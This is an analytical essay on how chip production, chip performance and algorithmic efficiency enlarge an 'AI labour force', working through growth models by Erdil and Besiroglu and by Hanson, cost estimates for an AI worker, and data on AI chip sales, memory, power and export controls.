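# How Chip Production, Chip Performance and Better Algorithms Expand the Combined Workforce of Humans and AI

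## Counting AI systems as workers

Economic growth models explain how much an economy produces in terms of its inputs. These are usually capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour (the work people do) and technology (the know-how that determines how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce). In the last few years, some economists and AI researchers have written models that also count AI systems as labour. They convert the work AI systems can do into a number of workers, called the AI labour force, and add it to the number of human workers to get the joint labour force.

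The AI part of that sum can grow in ways a human population cannot. Factories can make more AI chips, engineers can design more powerful ones, and researchers can find algorithms that get more work out of existing chips. The growth rate of the joint labour force depends on how fast these three changes happen and, at least as much, on the initial size of the AI part.

### Why labour is scarce

An economy can build more machines by investing part of its output, but it cannot add workers in the same way. A new worker takes around two decades to raise and educate, and a country cannot make a generation larger by investing more. Economists therefore let capital grow with investment in their models, but usually set labour growth outside the model, at about the rate of population growth.

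The restriction matters because capital alone has diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard production function in which output is proportional to labour to the power 0.7 times capital to the power 0.3. With labour fixed, doubling capital raises output by about 23%. Doubling it again raises output by another 23% but costs twice as much as the first doubling. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

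In the lecture slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek describes a Malthusian age in which land was scarce and labour was reproducible, followed by an industrial age in which capital became reproducible and labour became scarce. He forecasts that both labour and capital will be reproducible in the age of AI, which depends on how much human work AI systems can do. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theoretical literature and concludes that full automation of production would raise the growth rate dramatically. The size of the increase depends on how much an AI worker costs to build.

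### What counts as one AI worker

AI systems run on compute, or computing capacity. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs, either per second or in total. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data, and inference runs the finished model. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the model freely, but each running copy occupies chips. Training therefore determines what AI workers can do, and inference capacity limits how many can work at once.

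A human-equivalent worker is the AI capacity needed to do the work of one human in a stated set of tasks. The tasks must be stated because the compute needed to match a person varies between them. For each task, GATE divides the inference compute assigned to it by the compute needed to match one person at it, which rises exponentially with the task's complexity. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses the same division but allows the compute requirement to be infinite, in which case the number of AI workers for that task is zero, however many chips there are.

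Even for tasks that AI systems can do, estimates of how many workers they equal vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the hardware OpenAI had for running models in 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip). From that capacity and usage data, it estimates that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. Converting that output into a number of workers requires deciding how many tokens equal a person's working day.

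One way to count AI systems as workers is to assume that a token is worth the same whether a person or an AI produces it. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so OpenAI's hardware would amount to 80 million workers. Another way is to count the tokens an AI uses to do a person's work. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which makes the same hardware equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Other tasks would give different estimates. In translation, for instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

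An older method divides compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. At 10^15 operations per second per brain, OpenAI's hardware is equivalent to about 100,000 workers, roughly 70 times fewer than the median estimate. (Epoch AI gives the gap as 500 times, which does not match its own figures.) The brain method is hardly more reliable than the token method, although it looks more physical. Restrepo cites brain estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, which would cut the count by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. The brain method also counts 24 hours of thinking a day for each AI worker, while the token method counts eight.

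### The workforce identity

Whatever the task and method, the same four terms determine the size of the AI labour force:

AI workers = chips in use × performance per chip × share of capacity spent on running models × work done per operation

Chip performance is measured in operations per second, and work per operation is the human working time that one operation replaces. If 10^15 operations replace one second of human work, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, with half of their capacity running models, amount to 500 workers. If a better algorithm does the same work with half the operations, the same chips amount to 1,000 workers.

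"Chips in use" is a stock, but most published figures measure sales. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If additions keep growing by a constant factor, the total stock eventually grows by the same factor, though the two growth rates can differ for some time after a surge or a slump. The 2.5x figure combines two terms of the identity, the number of chips and the performance of each chip.

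Performance per chip is an average over all the chips in the data centres, old and new. In *GATE*, a hardware improvement affects only newly bought chips, while a software improvement raises what the entire existing stock can do. *GATE* defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

The share of capacity matters because AI developers are heavy users of their own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides their compute among research, training and inference, and only inference counts in the identity. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate put OpenAI's inference share at around 44%. Raising that share to 100% would have multiplied OpenAI's AI labour force by about 2.3, a gain that could not be repeated, while the other terms in the identity have more room to grow.

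Work per operation is the hardest term to observe. It depends on the model's efficiency and on how much of the chips' maximum rated speed is used. For OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that inference used only 5% to 30% of that maximum. Actual working capacity can therefore grow faster than rated compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6x in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6x. Counting rated operations alone would have missed the remaining factor of 1.8.

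### Multiplying growth factors, adding logarithms

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year. The terms of the identity are multiplied together, so their growth factors are too. If more and faster chips together contribute a factor of 2.5 a year, algorithms contribute a factor of 3, and the share of capacity spent on running models stays constant, the AI labour force grows by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 a year.

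Percentage increases cannot be added in this way. If one driver grows 2.5x (a 150% increase) and the other grows 3x (a 200% increase), the combined growth is 7.5x. That is a 650% increase, nearly twice the 350% sum. The other 300 percentage points come from better algorithms running on the additional chips, so there is no more reason to credit them to one driver than to the other.

The annual growth factors for chips and algorithms multiply, so their logarithms add. In base 2, each logarithm is the number of doublings in a year. Chips contribute 1.3 doublings and algorithms 1.6, so the AI labour force doubles 2.9 times a year, or about every four months. Dividing each driver's doublings by the total gives its log share of the growth, which is 45% for chips and 55% for algorithms. Epoch AI used this kind of accounting for the growth of training compute, where a 1.1x yearly increase in how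 fully developers use their hardware would explain 7% of the total.

How much faster AI research effort grows than human research effort depends on how one measures growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, multiplies 2.5x annual growth in inference compute by 10x annual growth in inference efficiency and gets an AI population that grows 25x a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, and the paper describes AI effort as growing more than 600 times faster, which is the ratio of the percentage growth rates, 2,400 to 4. The ratio of doublings per year is about 82. That gap is still enormous, and the paper's argument still holds, but 82 better indicates how much sooner AI effort would reach any given multiple of its present size than human effort would.

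### Adding the humans

The growth factor of the joint labour force is a weighted average:

total growth factor = human share × human growth factor + AI share × AI growth factor

Shares are measured at the start of the year. Suppose there are 100 human workers and one AI worker. The number of human workers grows 1% a year, and the number of AI workers grows 7.5x a year.

| | Human workers | AI workers | AI share of total | Growth of total over the year before |
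|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| After year 1 | 101 | 7.5 | 7% | 7% |
| After year 2 | 102 | 56 | 36% | 46% |
| After year 3 | 103 | 422 | 80% | 232% (3.3x) |
| After year 4 | 104 | 3,164 | 97% | 523% (6.2x) |

In every row, the AI labour force grows 7.5x per year. The combined workforce goes from growing 7% a year to more than tripling only because AI makes up a larger share of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about research, where the growth of total effort jumps when AI effort begins to rival human effort, even if AI progress doesn't accelerate.

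The slow growth of the joint labour force before that also follows from the arithmetic. If the AI labour force starts at 0.01% of the human one, the joint labour force grows by 1.06% in the first year instead of 1%, a difference too small for a statistical office to notice. About 2.3 years after the start, the AI labour force reaches 1% of the human one, which is where the table begins. Slow growth in the total is therefore poor evidence that the AI part is growing slowly, at least while that part is small.

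Errors in the starting count have a limited effect on the timeline. With growth of 7.5x a year, overcounting AI workers tenfold moves the whole timeline forward by a little over one year. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI, from 400,000 to 300 million, corresponds to a bit more than three years of growth. An error in the growth factor is worse because it compounds every year.

### What the arithmetic assumes

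Adding AI workers to human ones assumes that they are interchangeable. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which models research on better algorithms, explicitly assumes that an AI is a perfect substitute for a human AI researcher and takes a fixed amount of compute to run. *GATE* adds human and AI workers within each task that AI can do, but it treats different tasks as complements, so too few workers on the tasks AI cannot do will hold back output, and tripling the headcount need not triple production. According to Restrepo, the economy eventually reaches a point where human and AI workers can simply be added together, once AI can do all work and compute is abundant enough to automate everything that growth requires. If that is right, the sum is least reliable in the early years of the table, when AI systems can do some jobs but not others.

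The other assumption is that the drivers are independent of one another. The identity is true by definition either way, but using it to estimate what would happen if one driver slowed and the others continued requires this assumption. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress too. Cheaper inference may lead companies to buy more chips, or fewer. And if AI workers design chips and write algorithms, every term depends on the size of the AI labour force that it is used to explain. A log share of 45% for chips would then still correctly describe how past growth divided up, but it would not measure how much of that growth would have been lost without the chips.

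## A growth model in which AI workers can be built

How much AI workers would speed up economic growth depends on what each one costs. Erdil and Besiroglu use a very simple growth model to calculate how cheap an AI worker has to be for the economy to grow 30% a year. This is their threshold for "explosive" growth, about ten times the usual rate in rich countries.

Technology stands still in this model. Nobody invents anything, chips keep the same price, and all growth comes from building more AI workers and more equipment for them to use. (Models in which AI systems also do research can predict even faster growth, but they need assumptions about how hard new ideas are to find.)

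### The model

The model's production function is

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is yearly output, L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is capital in dollars. A is productivity, which stays constant. The exponent α is again 0.7.

The economy saves a fraction s of its output and invests it. A fraction f of the investment goes into AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and the rest goes into ordinary capital:

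new AI workers per year = s × f × Y / c

new capital per year = s × (1 − f) × Y

A textbook growth model has only the second equation. Adding the first removes the limit that scarce labour puts on growth, because the economy can buy AI workers to go with the machines.

### The steady growth rate

Suppose that AI workers have become so numerous that the human part of L is negligible, and that chips and machines never wear out. In a steady state, workers and capital grow at the same rate g, which is also the growth rate of output. Dividing each equation by the existing stock gives two expressions for g:

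g = s × f × Y / (c × L) = s × (1 − f) × Y / K

The two can only be equal if L/K = f / ((1 − f) × c), so a higher cost means fewer workers per dollar of capital. Putting this ratio back into the production function gives

g = s × A × c^(−α) × f^α × (1 − f)^(1−α)

Growth is fastest when f = α, which means 70% of investment goes into AI workers. The last two factors then multiply to 0.54, and the growth rate is proportional to s × c^(−0.7). Doubling the saving rate doubles growth. Halving the cost of an AI worker multiplies growth by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Growth doesn't double in this case because each worker also needs equipment, which has not become cheaper.

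To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu use American figures for 2019: output of $20 trillion a year, $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers. (Their table of inputs has 165 million workers, which would raise the growth rate by about 6%.) The result is

g ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

Growth therefore reaches 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker, c, is no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At the estimated cost of about $15,000, a saving rate of 0.2 is enough. Western countries have historically saved about that much, and Japan, China and Singapore have saved considerably more.

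At $15,000 per AI worker, the best mix gives each one about $6,400 of other capital, for a total of $21,400. Together they produce about $32,400 a year. Investing a fifth of that, $6,500, adds 30% to the stock of AI workers and other capital each year. By comparison, an American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital and produced $111,000. The AI economy produces far less per worker but grows quickly because adding a worker costs so little.

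### Where chips and algorithms enter

The cost of an AI worker is a ratio:

c = operations per second needed to match one person ÷ operations per second that a dollar of hardware delivers

Better algorithms lower c by reducing the numerator of the ratio, and chips that do more per dollar lower it by raising the denominator. In the model, halving c multiplies the growth rate by 1.6 in either case. A faster chip that costs proportionately more doesn't change c.

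Better algorithms also let existing chips do more, as in *GATE*, but the equations here leave out this advantage. If an algorithm halves the computation an AI worker needs, the number of AI workers doubles at once. With capital unchanged, output jumps by about 62%, in addition to growing faster because c is lower.

Chip production enters the model through investment, s × f × Y. Doubling investment raises growth more than halving c does, but investment can rise much less than c can fall. An economy that saves 20% of its output can raise its saving rate at most fivefold, which would leave nothing for consumption. A hundredfold fall in c would multiply growth by 25.

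The model assumes that any number of AI workers can be bought at the same price, and it leaves out the factories that make their chips. At the start of the transition, the economy has much more capital per worker than in the steady state, so it is best to put all investment into AI workers. Investing a fifth of American output in 2019, or $4 trillion, would buy 267 million AI workers in a year at $15,000 each, more than the country's entire human workforce. Growth would at first be well above 30%. But Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run perhaps 100 million such workers at most. According to Epoch AI, buyers worldwide spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, they would spend $240 billion a year, and the industry would have to grow about seventeenfold to supply $4 trillion worth.

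### An older model with falling computer prices

The economist Robin Hanson had reached a similar growth rate two decades earlier in a different way. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), first drafted in 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, also adds machine workers to human ones and lets investment buy as many of them as there is demand for.

Hanson's production function has three inputs: labour with an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers with 0.02, and all other capital with 0.5. The exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling everything raises output by about 70%. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Before machines can replace people, the growth rate is

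(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

Once they can, labour is something one buys at computer prices. Its exponent of 0.25 moves from population growth to the decline in computer prices:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Some jobs may stay exclusively human, for instance because customers value being served by a person. If labour's exponent for those jobs is 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

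The acceleration is the same size in both models but has different causes. In Hanson's model, nearly all of the fast growth comes from the continuing fall in computer prices. If prices stopped falling, the second formula would give 1/0.23, or 4.3%, which happens to be the growth rate before machine intelligence. In the later model, AI workers only have to be cheap; they don't have to keep getting cheaper. The difference comes from returns to scale. An economy can keep growing by copying itself if the exponents add up to 1, as in the later model, but not if they add up to 0.77, as in Hanson's. If c also kept falling in the later model, the growth rate would keep rising.

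The models also differ on wages. Hanson finds that once machines can do all jobs, the wage for human work falls as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on. People can still grow richer if they own a steady share of the capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a constant c sets a floor for the wage. With their numbers, competition would push the wage down to about $23,000 a year and hold it there.

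### What an AI worker costs

The $15,000 estimate starts from the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power sufficient for the tasks a brain performs. The accompanying summary from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough. One method, based on the signals that neurons send each other, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17. These hardware estimates apply to an AI worker only if its software uses the hardware about as efficiently as a brain does.

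At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of computing at one dollar for 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so matching a brain's computation would cost about $15,000.

That price doesn't follow from the inputs in their footnote, which are those of an Nvidia H100. The chip costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy, and runs for three years at 40% of a maximum speed of 4 × 10^15 operations per second. It therefore performs 1.5 × 10^23 operations for $60,000, or 2.5 × 10^18 per dollar. The footnote labels this three-year total as a yearly figure, so the $15,000 is roughly what it costs to employ an AI worker for one year. In the model, c has to be the price of a worker who then stays on the job, and the equations treat wear as negligible, so a one-year cost can't be used for c.

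At 40% of its maximum speed, the $60,000 chip does the work of 1.6 brains, so one AI worker costs $60,000 / 1.6 = $37,500 to buy. At that cost, the saving rate needed for 30% growth rises from 0.2 to 0.38. If the saving rate stays at 0.2, growth is 16%.

Two other inputs in the footnote look wrong, but the errors nearly cancel. The first is the H100's speed of almost 4 × 10^15 operations per second with eight-bit numbers. NVIDIA's datasheet gives that speed "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and the speed is half as high without it. The second is the energy bill, which is about ten times too high. A 700-watt chip running constantly for three years uses 18,400 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,800 at 15 cents each. Correcting both inputs gives $41,000 per AI worker.

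Chips have improved since then. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number), or 1.75 × 10^11 eight-bit operations per second. If chips again run at 40% of their maximum, an AI worker needs about $14,000 worth. The newest chips reach their full rating only with four-bit numbers, so the true eight-bit cost is somewhat higher.

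So the original $15,000 is now about right for the chips alone, but a chip also needs a server, a network, cooling, a power supply and a building. The brokerage Bernstein added these up in June 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, as 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. A rack of 72 chips costs about $9.1 million. A complete one-gigawatt data centre costs about $47 billion and holds 3,557 racks, or $13.3 million per rack.

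Bernstein rates a rack at 2.5 × 10^18 eight-bit operations per second. This speed, too, seems to assume sparsity, because its figure for the previous generation is twice what Epoch AI's data imply. At half the rated speed and 40% utilisation, a rack runs about 500 brains, and one AI worker costs around $26,000. With a saving rate of 0.2, growth is then 20%.

All these figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because they treat a brain's worth of hardware as one worker. Hardware can run for 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. If there is enough work to keep the AI busy around the clock, it replaces more than four people, and the cost per human-equivalent worker falls to about $6,000.

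| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | Growth at a saving rate of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figure | $15,000 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Same inputs, purchase cost | $37,500 | 0.38 | 16% |
| Chips only, end of 2025 | $14,000 | 0.19 | 31% |
| Complete data centre, 2026 | $26,000 | 0.30 | 20% |
| Complete data centre, working around the clock | $6,000 | 0.11 | 57% |
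| Complete data centre, brain at 10^16 operations per second | $260,000 | impossible | 4% |

The last row matters more than the dispute over the footnote. If matching a brain takes ten times as many operations, c is ten times higher and growth is five times lower. No saving rate would then produce 30% growth, since the economy would have to invest more than it makes. Counting the extra working hours raises growth to only 11%. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if the brain needs 10^16 operations per second. They expect cheaper hardware to make up the difference. At the rate they cite, prices halve every 2.5 years, so a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years.

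They also give reasons why an AI worker might cost less than a brain's worth of computing. A company can spread the cost of training over a vast number of copies, and it can copy only its best system, while an employer of humans has to hire people of varying ability. Nothing suggests that evolution found the most efficient way to turn computation into useful work, so software might become more efficient than the brain.

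For work that AI systems already do, we can estimate the cost of a worker without relying on the brain. Epoch AI's token-based estimate of 7 million digital workers on OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 15 workers per H100. At $26,000 per chip, that is under $2,000 per worker. Given the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate, the cost could be anywhere from about $40 to $31,000, and the estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. Still, it suggests that $26,000 per worker isn't absurdly low.

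### Wear, delays and dearer chips

So far the calculation has assumed that AI workers last forever, but Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. Depreciation lowers the growth rate by 0.7 times the depreciation rate of AI workers plus 0.3 times that of other capital, where the weights are the model's exponents. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if an AI worker costs $15,000 and both kinds of capital lose 30% a year, the saving rate has to double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. If an AI worker costs $26,000, chips last four years and other capital loses 5% a year, the economy would have to save about 47% of its output.

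Factories and data centres also take time to build. An appendix to the paper models this by letting investment lag behind the money set aside for it. A lag of about three years reduces growth from 30% to 19%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this reduction small enough to ignore next to the other uncertainties. It is small compared with a tenfold disagreement about the brain, but it is enough to take their central case below their own threshold.

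A harder problem is that the model holds the price of chips constant while demand for them grows rapidly. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they leave out the effect of demand on price, and the market in 2026 gives some idea of how large it can be. The hourly rent of an H100, by then a four-year-old chip, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips. By late November, a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is $83,000 a year, roughly twice what Epoch AI estimates such a chip cost to buy in 2025. The rent also pays for the server, the electricity and the owner's profit, but the market is still far from the model's assumption that anyone can add an AI worker at a fixed price.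 High rents give manufacturers a reason to expand, and future prices will depend partly on how fast they can.

### Robots, and more output versus better output

AI workers need robots as well as computing to do physical jobs such as bricklaying. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for an industrial robot of the kind that does spot welding. If every AI worker needed one, c would rise from $26,000 to $126,000 and growth at a saving rate of 0.2 would fall to about 7%. But many jobs need no robot, and one robot can work several shifts. Mass production would also bring the price down, though nobody knows how far. The model assumes that AI can do every job, and growth is harder to sustain if there are some it can't do.

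The objection they take most seriously is that people might not want ten times as much of what they already have. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people buy the same things. AI workers add to production without adding customers, unless one counts the AI systems' own consumption. Output per human would have to rise by 30% every year, in a model where nobody invents new products.

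Erdil and Besiroglu reply that there is a lot of room before that happens. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, and this would take more labour and resources but no new technology. This is a good answer for the first few doublings, at least for goods that are scarce because labour is scarce, but it doesn't apply to goods that more workers can't supply, such as a house in the best part of town. They concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if AI did little to speed up research, and they do not strongly endorse the model's numbers.

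## Making more chips

Adding AI workers means paying for chip factories, memory plants, data centres and power lines, and whichever of these expands most slowly limits how many chips come into use. Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model leaves out this limit, so money buys AI workers immediately and at a fixed price. So far, the infrastructure has kept up with very fast growth. The total computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, though the number of chips has grown much more slowly.

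### From investment to working chips

An AI chip starts as a silicon wafer in a fabrication plant, or fab. Over roughly three months, machines build circuits on the wafer layer by layer, and the fab then cuts it into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the logic dies for AI chips. Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the logic die. Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. The finished packages go into servers and racks, and a data centre supplies power and cooling.

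*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) adds up the cost of these parts for the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Version 7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays around $12,000 for it to Broadcom, which handles its physical design and production. More than half of the price is therefore Broadcom's margin, which matters if buyers ever run short of money.

The whole process takes months with existing factories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several more months after the sale for chips to reach a data centre and start working. A new fab or memory plant usually takes two years or more to build and equip. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, though a new power plant or grid connection can take longer than the building. Chip output over the next few months therefore depends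 mostly on existing factories, and output in 2028 depends on what companies decide to build now, unless AI speeds up factory construction.

### How fast sales are growing

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides the revenue from AI chips among the models, then divides each model's share by its price. It works out Google's numbers from Broadcom's revenue, Amazon's from the size of the data centres that use its chips, and Huawei's from analysts' reports. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts all the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their maximum speeds in eight-bit arithmetic. The top of a typical 90% interval for these estimates is about twice the bottom.

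Nvidia's own figures provide a check on these estimates. The company has disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Errors of this size hardly matter for measuring growth, because the total more than doubles every year.

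The 6x growth of 2023 came from the rush for chips that followed the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find this slowdown statistically significant, and it could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

In January 2026, Epoch AI had estimated the growth at 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. It also measured quarterly sales, but it fitted a single trend to all the data since 2022, which averaged the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed.

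A smaller part of the difference may arise because the figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only start in 2024, which makes their existing sales look like new growth in that year. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these companies accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its own table, they account for 25% of the computing capacity sold in the first quarter of that year. If they had always had that share, the trend since 2022 would be closer to 3x. They probably had less in 2022, so the correction should be smaller. In any case, 2.5x is the better figure for current growth.

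### More chips or more powerful chips

Sales of computing capacity can grow because companies sell more chips or because each chip is more powerful. Both happened at Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the company shipped about 800,000 TPUs, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The combined computing capacity of the shipped TPUs doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU was about 21% more powerful.

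However, the 65% jump may be a recovery from a dip. Epoch AI's January estimates put TPU sales in the third quarter of 2025 at around 780,000 chips, with a capacity of 0.8 million H100-equivalents. If the two estimates are comparable, capacity grew about 2.5x over the year while the number of chips barely changed. They may not be, because Broadcom's quarters don't quite match the calendar and Epoch AI may have revised its figures since.

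The same data give growth figures for all the companies that Epoch AI covers. The table compares the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, the latest period with complete figures in the January data.

| AI chips sold | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 6.0 million | 7.7 million | 1.3x |
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 3.4 million | 9.7 million | 2.8x |
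| Capacity per chip (H100-equivalents) | 0.57 | 1.26 | 2.2x |
| Amount spent on the chips | $73 billion | $135 billion | 1.8x |
| Maximum power draw of the chips | 2.7 gigawatts | 5.5 gigawatts | 2.0x |

(The last two rows slightly overstate growth, because the 2024 data lack the price and power of Amazon's oldest chips.)

A growth factor of 1.3 for the number of chips understates the industry's expansion. Nvidia's B200 has two large logic dies where the H100 has one, and it also has more memory. Epoch AI puts the B200's price at $37,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100. Replacing one H100 with one B200 leaves the number of chips unchanged but requires far more manufacturing. Nvidia's H20, by contrast, is a deliberately weakened chip for the Chinese market. In the first quarter of 2025, H20s made up 14% of all AI chips sold but only 2% of the computing capacity.

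For the growth model, spending is a better measure of chip production than the number of chips, because production enters the model through investment. Spending grew 1.8x, and the rest of the growth in capacity came from the price of computing falling by a factor of about 1.5.

### Sales and stock

AI workers run on all the chips in use, including those from earlier years. Suppose sales of computing capacity have grown 2.5x a year for a long time and every chip stays in use. If last year's sales were 100 units, sales in the years before were 40, 16, 6.4 and so on, and the total stock is about 167 units. Last year's sales therefore make up 60% of all computing capacity.

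So the stock keeps growing for some time after sales stop growing. If companies sell 100 units again next year, the stock rises from 167 to 267, or by 60%. The same sales add about 38% in the second year and 27% in the third.

"Flat" here means annual sales stay the same. If sales instead stay at the level of the latest quarter, the stock's growth slows less, because that quarter was well above the average for its year. The stock then grows by 82% in the first year and 45% in the second.

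Chip retirements make little difference to the stock while sales are growing quickly. If every chip lasts exactly four years, ignoring retirements overstates the stock by less than 3%. Retirements matter more once sales are flat, because the stock would then stop growing after four years, at about two and a half times its starting size.

The actual stock of chips has recently grown faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, although new installations were only 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster because it included so few chips from before the surge. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers acquired about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023 combined and 5.3 million in 2024, for a total of 6.9 million. Adding 2.7 times the 2024 figure, or about 14.3 million, brought the stock to about 21 million in 2025.

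These sales figures include delivered chips that are not yet installed. If installation takes three months and sales grow 2.5x a year, the working stock is about 20% smaller than the delivered stock. If it takes six months, the working stock is 37% smaller. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, but a shortage of data centres would lengthen the delay, and the number of AI workers would grow more slowly than we would estimate from chip sales.

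### Memory and packaging

AI chip output can grow quickly where chipmakers can take over capacity from other products. Advanced fabs also produce processors for phones and computers, and AI companies can outbid the makers of those products for existing fab capacity. Much less of the right kind of packaging capacity is available to divert.

Manufacturers can make more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by switching production from ordinary memory, which leaves less for phones and computers, but after that they need new plants. Only three companies supply most of the world's memory. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that tight supply had given these companies unprecedented power over prices. A memory shortage limits the number of chips and makes each one more expensive.

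This shortage has not stopped the expansion. While it was under way, Broadcom doubled the computing capacity of its TPU shipments in a single quarter. The company's revenue from AI chips and networking was $16.7 billion in that quarter, 221% more than a year earlier, and Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that it expected $21.7 billion in the next. Broadcom has an incentive to sound optimistic, but its forecast for the next quarter deserves more trust than its forecast for 2027 because it knows how much memory and packaging it has reserved for that quarter.

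### Power and data centres

The chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 can draw up to 5.5 gigawatts. A data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. These chips therefore required around 11 gigawatts of new capacity. If the capacity required keeps doubling every year, the chips sold in the same months of 2027 will need around 44 gigawatts. By comparison, all AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as the state of New York.

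The largest sites show that developers can still build very quickly. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The power record grows more slowly because newer chips do more computation per watt. These records reflect what a determined owner can build at the best location, so they give little indication of how many such locations there are.

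*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The cut was only 3%, and Microsoft had the money. Power and construction are already slowing expansion slightly, and they will matter more as spending doubles.

### Export controls

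American export controls have greatly affected where AI chips go but have had little effect on how many are made. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. After the US government blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia's sales of that chip fell from about 360,000 in the first quarter to 17,000 in the third. Over the same period, the whole industry's quarterly sales of computing capacity rose by 43%.

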